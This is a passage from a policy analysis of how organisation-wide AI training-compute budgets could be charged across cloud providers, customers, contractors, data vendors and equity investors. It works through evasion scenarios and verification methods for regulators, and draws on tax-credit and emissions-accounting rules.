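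The comparison works best when one of the two companies has no reason to lie, which is roughly P's position if only Lab A is charged. Under the joint rule, hiding a unit saves allowance for both companies, so both have a motive to collude. This is a strong argument for charging only one side. The law could also charge P for any training that no customer has claimed. P would then want Lab A to confirm its total every month, and might refuse to rent to a company that would not.

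If both companies leave out the same 8 units, the regulator needs a third record to detect the omission. Payment records are one possibility, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* treats cost and compute as safeguards for each other. Eight units take about 448 million H100-hours, which would cost Lab A around $900 million at $2 an hour. An auditor would probably notice a payment of that size. An inspector could also ask P what its chips were doing in those hours.

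Neither check would work if the companies agreed to misreport the 8 units as inference. The invoices, payments and fleet size would all match that account, and only evidence of what the chips were computing could reveal the lie. Inspectors must also be sure they are seeing the right machines. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China, in which non-working replicas with serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection.

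### Contracts that cross a border

Double reporting is harder when the two companies are regulated by different governments, and the compute can also be charged incorrectly. Suppose Q owns a data centre in Country X, and Lab A, based in Country Y, rents it for 7 units of training. Each country has a training budget but charges only companies based there.

| | Country Y charges customers | Country Y charges providers |
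|---|---|---|
| **Country X charges providers** | Q and Lab A are each charged 7 | Only Q is charged 7 |
| **Country X charges customers** | Only Lab A is charged 7 | Nobody is charged |

This can happen even when both countries choose their rules carefully. A country with many data centres and few AI labs might prefer to charge customers, most of whom are foreign. A country with many labs and few data centres might prefer to charge providers, most of which are foreign. If X charged customers and Y charged providers, Lab A could train as much as it liked in X without counting against either country's budget. But a lab based in X that rented chips in Y would count against both budgets, once as a customer in X and once through its provider in Y.

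A joint rule in both countries would charge Q and Lab A 7 units each, so no compute would go uncounted. But if only Country Y had a budget, its joint rule would encourage developers to rent abroad, because renting from a provider in Y would use two Y allowances and renting from Q would use one. An equal split would be worse, because Y would count only 3.5 of the 7 units and nobody would count the rest.

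Countries could avoid most of this with an order of priority. If the customer's country had a training budget, it would charge the job to the customer. Otherwise, the provider's country would charge the provider. Q would have to find out where Lab A's ultimate parent was based, as American rules now require for some overseas data centres, and send its records to Y's regulator. A lab could still move to a country with a very generous budget, so the countries would also need to agree on the limits.

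American export controls had a one-sided gap of this kind for years, because they covered sales of advanced chips but not most remote rentals. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act in response, and Gottheimer complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reports would be of little use for a training budget, because a missing report could mean either that nothing had happened or that the provider had chosen not to report it.

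### Compute accounting between states

Proposals for international agreements on AI focus more on measuring compute than on identifying whose it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight of these proposals. Five include reports on compute use, two include know-your-customer checks by providers, and only one includes both. Another restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

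The draft treaty that restricts such access would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of a unit, and require each state to prevent any "entity within its jurisdiction" from conducting one. If Lab A trained on Q's chips, Country Y would clearly be responsible for Lab A, and Country X might also be responsible because the chips were there. This overlap helps enforce a ban, since either state can stop the run, but a budget would still need a rule for whose total the run counted towards. The treaty is more precise about chips that cross a border. The sending and receiving states must both coordinate with an international body on the route, custody and receipt. A similar notice for large rentals would give both regulators a record of the same contract.

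*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes *compute accounting*, which a data centre could use to prove that it had not hosted a forbidden training run. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors verify as much of it as they can, for example by rerunning small parts of a job on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for such a run.

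P's fleet has about 2.24 billion chip-hours a year. If P had used 6 units of its budget, it would have to account for more than 90% of those hours, because 4 more units would fit into the other 10%, or about 224 million hours. Under a customer rule, even this might not be enough, because the unexplained hours could belong to any of P's customers, and a lab with 1 unit left could break its limit in a quarter of those hours.

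Baker and colleagues use the same term for a comparison between the compute that a site could supply and the compute that its declared jobs would need. The difficulty is that a chip's utilisation, the share of its top speed that it achieves, can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%. They suggest three ways to deal with this:

- Assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently, and work out how many chip-hours they should have taken.
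- Estimate the operations from measurements such as power use, and limit how many extra operations a job may repeat.
- Compare each job's pattern of power use and data traffic with the pattern that such a job should produce.

The first method is the simplest, but it depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. Suppose that P truthfully declares 40 units of work, done at a quarter of the chips' rated speed. An inspector who assumes a third of rated speed will conclude that the work needed only 1.68 billion chip-hours. At that speed, P could have done about 13 more units in the other 560 million chip-hours, so they will look suspicious. If the inspector instead assumes a quarter but P has secretly reached a third, P can hide those 13 units. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high efficiency and help honest operators reach it. That protects the limit better, but an error of this size is larger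 than a year's allowance in the example.

Most of the equipment the other methods need doesn't exist yet. Ansari finds that the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty are generally speculative or still need research, and that those available now are of limited use for this. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the methods they review to need years of development, though they think inspectors with enough physical access could often do without these methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence from the data that enters and leaves a cluster. This could help expose training that both companies had labelled as inference, but it would not find undeclared clusters.

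Undeclared clusters are a problem for every way of dividing the charge, because neither side files a record. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Most of the rest belong to small companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site of that size could do about 1.6 units of training a year, so seven sites just under that size would be enough to double Lab A's allowance.

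## Training and data generation done by a contractor

Suppose that P and Company C both report the 4 units that P's engineers used to train C's model. The regulator then knows how much training was done and where, but still has to decide whose training it was. Cloud companies and specialist firms now sell everything from an empty server to a finished model, and the more of the work a contractor does, the weaker the case for charging only the customer.

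### From bare chips to made-to-order models

| Service | Who picks the data and method | Who runs the job | Who holds the weights | Who may reuse the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip rental | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Managed cluster | Customer | Customer, on machines that the provider keeps working | Customer | Customer |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Customer picks the data and chooses from the provider's methods | Provider's software | Provider | Customer, inside the service |
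| Continued training from a provider's unfinished model | Both contribute data; provider supplies the recipes | Customer starts it on the provider's platform | Usually the provider, in the customer's account | Customer, inside the service |
| Model built to order | Contractor's researchers, with the customer's data | Contractor | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells most of this range. Customers can rent a dedicated cluster or use a "serverless" service, where they don't deal with individual machines. They can choose a ready-made training method or write their own training loop, the code that feeds data to the model and updates it.

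A customer that rents bare chips gets both the weights and the use of the model it trains, but one that fine-tunes through an interface gets only the use. Under the service terms that AWS (2026) updated in May, customers have exclusive use of any model they customise on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. AWS may use such a model only to run the service or to comply with the law. But customers may not extract weights from AWS's AI services, so they can't take the model elsewhere. If a training budget charged whoever holds the weights, AWS would be charged for thousands of jobs that it didn't choose, on models that it can't use for its own purposes. Charging whoever has the use of the model makes more sense here.

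Nova Forge, another Amazon service, lets a customer start from a checkpoint, a copy of one of Amazon's Nova models saved partway through training. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, customers can mix their own data with Amazon's selected data at every later stage of training, so that the model learns their subject without losing general skills such as reasoning. For reinforcement learning, customers can score the model's attempts with their own software, such as a physics simulator. AWS promises that "Every model you build stays yours", but Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, points out that Amazon's documentation doesn't describe a way to export the weights.

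At the far end of the range, Applied Compute (2026) builds custom models for companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. In August it opened a private test version of its internal training platform to outside teams. A customer's researchers can now choose an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), bring their own data, and start training with a few dozen lines of code. The platform includes an AI agent called Ari, which monitors training runs, reads the model's practice attempts, and takes action even when the customer's staff are offline. A customer's engineer might start a job on Friday and the contractor's agent might change it on Saturday. Who runs the job is therefore a poor basis for deciding whom to charge, because the contractor and the customer may both run it.

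The contractor also learns from the work. AWS's terms bar it from using a customer's content to compete with that customer's products, but let it use information about how customers use its services to improve those services. If P's engineers train a 4-unit model for Company C, they learn which methods work at that scale, and P can use those methods in its own models. A regulator couldn't measure this experience, so it couldn't charge P for it. A company like P can therefore keep improving its methods on compute charged to customers after its own budget has run out.

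### One base model and many customers

Most customers of these services adapt a model that someone else trained. Suppose P's own 6 units all went into one base model, and 30 companies each spend 0.2 units adapting it. The chips do 12 units of work in total. A budget could count the base model's 6 units in several ways.

| Method | Charge to P | Charge to each customer | Total charges |
|---|---|---|---|
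| Everyone who uses the base pays for all of it | 6 | 6.2 | 192 |
| Customers share the base equally | 0 | 0.4 | 12 |
| P pays for the base, and customers pay for what they add | 6 | 0.2 | 12 |

The first method counts one training run against allowances 31 times. Sharing the base among customers gives the right total, but nobody knows how many customers there will be when training happens. The first customer would start with a charge of 6.2 units, which would shrink as others signed up. P would get its whole allowance back, even though it decided to build the model and still sells it.

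The third method is the most sensible, and it also works for unfinished models. If a customer takes a checkpoint 4 units into P's 6-unit run and adds 1 unit, the customer is charged for 1 and P is still charged for 6. Unlike the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify models, this method charges for every addition, although a budget could exempt tiny ones. For example, AWS describes an energy-market model built from 86,000 training examples and Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). If each example was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), one pass through the data would take roughly four H100-hours.

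*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* does not settle how to treat closely related models built from the same base model, but suggests that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models instead of single models. An organisation-wide training budget already applies to the developer instead of to single models.

The third method fails if the base model has only one real customer. Suppose Lab A has half a unit left and P has 4 units. P trains a 4-unit base model "for general use", and only Lab A adapts it, using its last half-unit. Lab A then has a 4.5-unit model but is charged for only 0.5 units. To prevent this, the regulator would have to charge Lab A for the base model as well if Lab A had ordered it or P had built it to Lab A's specification.

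### Borrowed names and exclusive licences

Under a customer rule, a contractor that runs short of allowance can use a customer's. After its 4-unit order, Company C has 6 units left and no use for them. P proposes that C order a second model, of 6 units, which P has designed for its own products. C signs as the customer and pays a token fee, and P keeps a licence to use the model however it likes. The 6 units count against C's allowance. P now has 12 units' worth of models for its own use and still has 4 units of its allowance left. P could make the same arrangement with every company that trains nothing, gaining up to 10 units a year from each.

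The trick doesn't work under a provider rule or a joint rule, because both charge P for everything run on its chips. Under a customer rule, an inspector might detect it from the price. Six units take about 336 million H100-hours, which would cost $672 million at $2 an hour, so a nominal fee would be hard to explain. The inspector could also check who chose the data and which company used the model afterwards.

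A lab can also do the reverse and have training it wants charged to someone else. Suppose Lab A has cut back to 10 units but wants another 4. It asks P to train a 4-unit model as P's own and then license it exclusively to Lab A. On paper, nobody has ordered any training. P decides to train, runs the job and owns the model, so the 4 units are charged to P, and Lab A only buys a finished product. Lab A ends the year with the use of 14 units of training.

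A common-control test would miss this because P and Lab A are independent companies. The regulator could instead charge any company that agreed to take exclusive rights in a model before its training ended, and presume such an agreement if an exclusive licence follows within a year. The presumption would catch some honest buyers, who would need a chance to show that they made their agreement after training ended. The rule would also miss a licence that is formally open to everyone but priced so high that only Lab A would buy it. A commitment to pay, made before training begins, is probably better evidence than whether the licence is called exclusive.

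Neither arrangement adds to the total allowance, since each uses units that C or P could have used otherwise. A government that only wanted to limit the total might let companies trade allowances openly, as they trade pollution permits. If it wants to limit what any one lab can build, it has to find out which lab benefits from the contracted work.

### Tests from research tax credits

Many governments give companies tax relief for research spending, so tax authorities have for decades had to decide whether research done under contract counts as the contractor's or the customer's. Without a rule, both could claim relief for the same work.

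American law has two tests for whether a researcher can claim the credit, one of which depends on who bears the financial risk. Under the federal regulation (eCFR), a customer who has to pay even if the research fails has funded the work. A payment that depends on the research succeeding doesn't count as funding, so the researcher can claim the credit if it also passes the other test.

The Tax Adviser describes a 1995 appeals court decision, *Fairchild Industries*, as the foundational case on risk. Fairchild designed a training aircraft, the T-46A, under a contract that required the US Air Force to pay for the research only if it succeeded. Tax Notes quotes the court's conclusion that the research tax credit goes to "the person that bears the financial risk of failure".

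The other test is whether the researcher keeps substantial rights in the results. If it doesn't, it can't claim anything, even if it took all the risk. If it does, regulations applied by the IRS, the American tax authority, let it count its own spending to the extent that nobody else funded it. Experience that a contractor gains from the work isn't a substantial right, so what P's engineers learned from C's model wouldn't count.

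The United Kingdom puts more weight on who decided that the research should happen. Under rules for accounting periods that began in April 2024 or later, the customer normally claims the tax relief if it intended or expected, when it signed the contract, that the contractor would do that sort of research. The contractor claims the relief if the customer only wanted a product and the contractor decided to do research to make it.

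Here is how the tests would treat C's 4 units under different contracts.

| Terms between C and P | American tests | British test |
|---|---|---|
| C pays by the hour, and P keeps no rights | C | C |
| C pays only if the model works, and P keeps no rights | Nobody | C |
| C pays only if the model works, and P may reuse it | P | C |
| C repays 80% of P's costs, and both may use the model | C for 3.2 units, P for 0.8 | C |
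| C orders customer-service software, and P decides to train a new model for it | Depends on payment and rights | P |

The second row would be a serious loophole in a training budget. The customer can't claim the tax credit because it took no risk, and the contractor can't claim it because it kept no rights. Tax Notes calls this an asymmetry. An unclaimed tax credit costs the government nothing, but if a budget copied the rule, P and C could avoid being charged for 4 units by agreeing that C would pay only for a working model.

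Companies also want tax credits but would not want these charges, so a contractor that now argues that it took the risk would argue the opposite under a budget. Past court decisions may therefore be less of a guide than they seem. Some tax audit practices are still useful. The federal regulation requires auditors to consider all the agreements between the two companies, not only the research contract, which would help to expose a side letter that gives P a licence. A guide from the State of Indiana warns auditors that they may meet fixed-price, time-and-materials and cost-plus contracts. They have to read each contract to find out who pays for a failure.

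The division in the fourth row follows US tax rules for partly funded research. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a researcher spends $150, of which $126 would qualify for a tax credit, and receives $100 in funding. The rules assign a proportionate $84 of that funding to the qualifying work, so the researcher can claim the other $42. Applied to compute, this approach would produce different shares for each contract, and the shares might not be known until the job was over. In another example, a customer agrees to repay 80% of a researcher's expenses over two years. The researcher can't yet tell how much of the first year's work the customer has funded, so it can't claim for that work in its first tax return. A training budget would need to do the opposite and charge the compute in full until the companies settle their shares.

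The British test suits a budget better, because it would charge the company that could have chosen not to train. Company C would clearly be charged, since it knew that a custom model would require training. Lab A would be charged for the run under the exclusive licence, even though P owns the model, because it expected a 4-unit run when it approached P. The British rules also let the contractor claim when the customer can't, as is the case for most foreign companies. A regulator could similarly charge P whenever it had no authority over the customer.

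The British test works poorly when a contractor has a customer sign the order for a model that the contractor wants. When C signs the order for P's 6-unit model, it knows that training will follow, so C would be charged for a model it doesn't want. The American test of rights is more useful here because P keeps a licence. A budget could combine the two tests by charging the customer that ordered the training, and also charging the contractor the full amount if it may use the model for itself. P would then gain nothing by having C sign the order, and a contractor that hands over the model and keeps only its experience would not be charged. The American test of financial risk seems the least useful of the three, because the company that would have lost money on a failed model may have no use for a successful one.

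### Parts of training that leave no training run

A developer can also outsource the work that feeds a training run while doing the run itself. It might buy synthetic (AI-generated) data, hire a company to carry out and grade practice runs for reinforcement learning, or use *distillation*, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A rule based on who ordered the training wouldn't cover any of these, because none of them is an order for a model.

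Generating training data can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a contractor uses a model with 1 trillion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 0.2 units. If Lab A then trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on those tokens, the training takes only 0.06 units. A regulator that counted only the training run would miss more than three-quarters of the compute. It would miss even more if the contractor had also generated text that it discarded before delivery because of poor quality.

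Practice runs are especially easy to move to a contractor. Suppose they make up 6 of Lab A's 18 units. A contractor signs up as an ordinary customer of Lab A's model, sets it millions of tasks, grades the answers and sells the graded answers back to Lab A as training data. P's meters record the work as inference, Lab A's records show it as service to a customer, and the contractor hasn't trained anything. Lab A's total falls from 18 units to 12, and the other 6 don't appear in anyone's account under a provider rule, a customer rule or a joint rule.

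A limit on shares would reward this even more, because the practice runs would count as service to customers. If Lab A used 60 units of compute in all, its training share would fall from 30% to 20% even though its chips did the same work. AI Futures Project noticed this problem in its own plan for a minimum share of outside inference. It suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from their customers' use of their models. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to check how companies use their compute, if the penalties were harsh enough.

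Dean and Larsen list the use of external compute among the ways around their accounts that worry them most, because a company can do it without any explicit deception. The company can report accurately on every chip it uses and still leave out work that somebody else did for it. They recommend that companies state in their reports that they are not doing this, and publish the reports through a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures, so that executives have a strong reason to make sure the statement is true.

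The accounts count data generation as capabilities work when the company does it on its own compute. The log also records whether the company trains on each answer its models give to customers or staff. In the example of an unrestricted company, 2% of all compute goes to serving customers with answers that the company then trains on, which raises the total for capabilities from 64% to 66%. This practice is becoming common. Applied Compute encourages its customers to record how people use their models and to train the next version on the results. The log for a training budget would need the same entry. Otherwise, the provider would record this compute as inference and nobody would correct it.

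A developer can get research as well as data from outside. Lifland points out that auditors would have to check that a company wasn't bringing in research done by its own publicly released models, or using other companies' models for its R&D. These checks matter more for a cap on R&D than for a training budget, since much of this research would involve no training.

### Banning the data or charging for it

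A ban on buying AI-generated data would stop a lot of ordinary trade, though it would be simple to state. Developers buy data from many specialist firms. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) objects that American firms are selling such data to Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Some vendors also sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces and graded tasks in which a model practises.

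People produce much of this data, but they may use AI to draft a question, translate an answer or check for mistakes. A newspaper archive may include articles that a chatbot helped to write. If the ban covered all of this, developers could buy hardly any recent text. If it covered only data that was "mainly" AI-generated, vendors and auditors would argue about what "mainly" meant. An environment may contain very little AI-generated material, and the heavy computing starts only when a model practises in it, so a sensible ban would allow a vendor to sell the environment but not a million attempts that a model had already made in it.

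*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* instead proposes counting compute that a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, which covers most outsourced work. Developers often don't know how much compute went into answers from somebody else's private model, so the paper lets them make reasonable estimates from context and the market price of compute, as long as they explain the estimates in an itemised report. It would exclude work that only reduces risks to society. If Lab A hired a firm to train its model to refuse criminal requests, it could exclude that compute if it gave auditors a rigorous argument that the work hadn't also made the model more capable.

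Under this kind of charge, Lab A could buy what it liked, and the compute would count towards its 10 units. If it spent $100 million on AI-generated data and an H100-hour cost $2, the purchase could account for at most 50 million hours, or about 0.9 units, unless the vendor sold at a loss. The true figure would be lower because the price also covers staff and profit, so Lab A would have a reason to get better records from the vendor. If a vendor sold the same data to ten labs, basing the charge on price would also divide it among them, since each lab pays for only part of the work.

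Ordinary data purchases would use little of a developer's budget. The six Chinese labs' $500 million would come to about 4.5 units in total even if it had all gone on chip time, and labelling firms spend much of their money on people. A budget could exempt purchases below 0.01 units, or about $1.1 million of chip time, if repeated purchases from the same vendor were added together. The charge should apply when a developer buys the data, not when the vendor generates it. AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate data in advance, and a vendor could likewise stockpile data before a budget took effect.

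The paper measures the total compute for one model, and two of its principles need changes before they can be used in an organisation-wide budget. The first is that the compute used to train a teacher model should be counted along with the student's, to close what the paper calls the distillation loophole. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model leaves out the training of R1, a stronger model from which V3 partly learned. A training budget already covers a developer's own teacher, at least if both training runs fall in the same period. But if ten labs bought outputs from someone else's 6-unit teacher, counting the teacher for each lab would add 60 units for one run. Here too, the owner should be charged for the teacher, unless a buyer ordered its training, and each buyer should be charged for the outputs it ordered.

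The other change concerns open models. The paper exempts them because their records are often poor and anyone can use them without effort. It suggests an exception for models that the developer itself released within about six months before the new project began. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-trained model and leave that work out of the count. Under a budget, that work has already been charged to the developer, so publishing the model wouldn't help it. But P might train a model and publish it because Lab A asked it to. The paper's rule that formal partners count as one developer would cover a written agreement but not an informal understanding. P's competitors could also use the published model, which is probably a better deterrent than the accounting rule.

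If developers were charged for purchased data, they would still have one legal way to save allowance, which is to get more of their data from people instead of machines. According to the paper, data from people is expensive but involves almost no computing, while data from machines is cheap but uses a lot. A lab near its limit would probably hire more people to write and grade examples.

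## Compute supplied in exchange for shares

If Lab A pays P in cash, P earns the same whether Lab A's models succeed or fail. If P takes shares instead, it gains when the models do well, and it may get some say in how Lab A is run. Several of the biggest suppliers of AI compute now own part of the developers they supply. A customer rule charges only the developer, so a legislature that adopts one has to decide whether such an investor should bear part of the charge. (Under a provider rule or a joint rule, P already bears a charge for everything that Lab A trains on its chips.)

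### How the deals work

In the simplest *compute-for-equity deal*, the supplier provides computing time in exchange for shares. Lab A's 18 units take about a billion H100-hours, which would cost $2 billion at $2 an hour. P could give Lab A credits for those hours in return for $2 billion of new shares, without either paying cash. Microsoft's early funding of OpenAI worked partly like this. Semafor reported in November 2023 that a large part of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised was to come as cloud computing.

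More often, the supplier invests cash and the developer promises to spend money with the supplier. Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026 and had another $15 billion available under a financing agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036. Google got the right to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the price of Anthropic's public offering, and Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity.

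The contracts tie some of the investment to results, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which reviews the exhibits to Anthropic's October filing. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the details of both.

In such arrangements, the investor's money can come back to it as revenue, which is why critics call them circular. Amazon's $18 billion, however, is only about a sixth of what Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers, lenders and other shareholders, so it would be a mistake to treat Amazon as paying for all the training on its machines.

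Chip-makers invest too, even though cloud companies buy most of their chips. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). At the same time, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity, which runs on Nvidia chips. Two months earlier, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed a non-binding letter of intent that tied investment more closely to purchases. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as each gigawatt of its systems came into use. In October 2025, AMD, a rival chip-maker, instead granted its customer OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, also in stages, as OpenAI deployed AMD's chips.

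A supplier can also help a developer by guaranteeing its debts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction. AI XPV buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom must then cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Google gives similar support to the data centres that will house the chips. In return for its support at one of them, Google received rights to buy shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf, which does not train AI models.

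There is little reason to charge the compute to a guarantor while the developer pays its rent, because the guarantor neither chooses the training nor receives the model. If Broadcom took over the lease and trained a model on the chips, it would be an ordinary customer from then on. A rule that charges providers would charge AI XPV, which owns the chips. AI XPV does no AI research of its own, but it would quickly reach a limit of 10 units, because a gigawatt of these chips could do more than 150 units of work a year.

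In the last kind of deal, the supplier gets an option to buy the whole developer. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, announced in April 2026 that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would train on SpaceX's Colossus machines. SpaceX supplied the chips, and Cursor contributed staff, data, prompts and code. SpaceX could then buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to "work together", according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, confirms that the company would pay for Cursor in shares.

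SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, at a value of $60 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*; Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Two days earlier, the companies had released Grok 4.6, a model they had trained together. Because of the deal, Cursor dropped a funding round that was already under way, according to a Bloomberg report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

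### Which rights justify a charge

In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using information the FTC obtained through its legal powers. The cloud companies received substantial shareholdings and certain rights to share in the developers' revenue. They also received some rights to be consulted, to control decisions or to be the exclusive supplier, which varied by deal. The developers had to spend much of the money invested on the investor's cloud. They got discounted compute, and the cloud companies got access to some of the developers' technology and to confidential technical and business information.

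The FTC's staff worried that the partnerships could hurt competition by making it harder for a developer to change suppliers and for other AI companies to get compute and engineers. Some of the rights in these partnerships matter much more than others for a training budget.

Gaining from Lab A's training through shares or revenue rights is not enough reason to charge P. A pension fund that holds Lab A's shares gains too, and charging the fund would achieve nothing because it trains no models. If Lab A promises to spend money with P, the regulator gets better records of Lab A's training, but P gets no influence over what Lab A trains. The case for charging P is stronger if P can order or block a training run, because the decision to train is then partly P's.

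The best reason to charge an investor for a lab's training compute is probably that the investor has a right to use the finished models. If Lab A and its investor P each use 10 units of compute for training, and P can put Lab A's models into its products as freely as its own, P benefits from 20 units.

On this basis, the case for charging Microsoft is stronger than the case for charging Amazon or Google. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the company and rights to its models and products until 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for customers, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft can therefore run a model that OpenAI trained and keep the revenue, almost as if it had trained the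 model itself. By contrast, when Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic books the revenue.

It is harder to decide how much to charge the investor. For managed training, a sensible rule would charge a contractor in full if it is allowed to use the customer's model for itself. Applied to investors, the same rule would charge Microsoft for all of OpenAI's training, because Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models. If OpenAI used its whole allowance of 10 units, Microsoft would have nothing left for its own models unless it gave up the licence. A milder rule would charge Microsoft only for the OpenAI models it puts into its products, so it could turn down a model that wasn't worth the allowance.

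### Ownership share and control

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions face a similar problem when they own part of another business. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2004), which many large companies follow, lets them report by ownership share or by control. Under the first method, a company that owns 20% of a refinery reports 20% of the refinery's emissions. Under the second, it reports all the emissions if it controls the refinery and none if it doesn't.

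Suppose P holds 20% of Lab A. If the limit counts compute by ownership share, P adds 3.6 of Lab A's 18 units to its own 6, for a total of 9.6, just within the limit of 10. If the limit counts compute by control, P adds nothing until it controls Lab A, and then it adds all 18 units.

| P's stake in Lab A | P's total by ownership share | P's total by control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 12% | 8.2 | 6 |
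| 20% | 9.6 | 6 |
| 27% | 10.9 | 6 |
| 49% | 14.8 | 6 |
| 51% | 15.2 | 24 |
| 100% | 24 | 24 |

The table assumes that each share carries one vote and that control starts at a majority. It also uses the 18 units of compute that Lab A used for training before any limit applied. If Lab A cut back to 10 units to meet its own limit, a 20% stake would add 2 units to P's total, and control would add all 10.

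The control method gives P a reason to stop at 49%. P could collect almost half of Lab A's profits without using any allowance, while another 2% of the shares would put it 14 units over the limit. Lowering the threshold to 25% would only give P the same reason to stop at 24%.

Investors can also own a large part of a company without having any votes. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%, Rijo reports. Anthropic's strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust can appoint most of the board. If control were defined by votes, none of Anthropic's suppliers would come close to controlling it, however many Class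 N shares they bought.

A regulator could instead judge control by the supply contracts, since a developer that loses most of its chips can't train much. But nearly every large provider could take that many chips away from its biggest customers, whether or not it owns shares in them, so the rule would count ordinary rentals against providers' limits.

Counting by ownership share avoids the sudden jump. P could hold up to about 22% of Lab A before going over its limit, or 40% if Lab A trained only 10 units, and each extra share would use up a little of its allowance. But P's total would depend on decisions it doesn't make. Suppose P trains 9 units itself and owns 20% of Lab A, which trains 5. P is exactly at its limit. If Lab A then doubles its training to 10 units, as the law allows, P goes 1 unit over without having trained anything more.

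The law would also have to add P's share to P's account without taking it off Lab A's. If the shareholders' portion came off Lab A's account, Lab A could sell 45% of itself to a pension fund and be charged for only 9.9 of its 18 units. The fund would be charged for the other 8.1, using allowance it would never need for anything else.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as ownership. Amazon made its first $8 billion of investments in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. A strict count of shares would give Amazon no stake until the notes converted, so a budget should treat them as already converted. Options are harder to count. Before August, SpaceX had the right to buy all of Cursor but didn't yet own it. Counting the option as 100% ownership would have charged SpaceX for a company it might never buy, while counting it as zero would have ignored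 the main thing SpaceX received for its compute.

The emissions standard also lets companies leave out investments that give them no significant influence. Accountants usually presume such influence only when an investor holds at least about 20% of the votes. A budget with the same exception would charge nothing for a stake like Amazon's. That seems reasonable for an investor with no say in the training and no special access to the models, but the regulator would need to see the contracts to know whether an investor meets both conditions.

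### What an invoice leaves out

Payment in shares makes a training budget stated in dollars much less reliable, though a legislature might choose dollars because some laws measure a developer's size by its spending. Lab A could buy the same 18 units in several ways.

| How Lab A pays | Invoice from P | Lab A's own cash | Units on P's meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price in cash | $2 billion | $2 billion | 18 |
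| Half price, plus $1 billion of shares | $1 billion | $1 billion | 18 |
| Credits, in return for $2 billion of shares | Nothing | Nothing | 18 |
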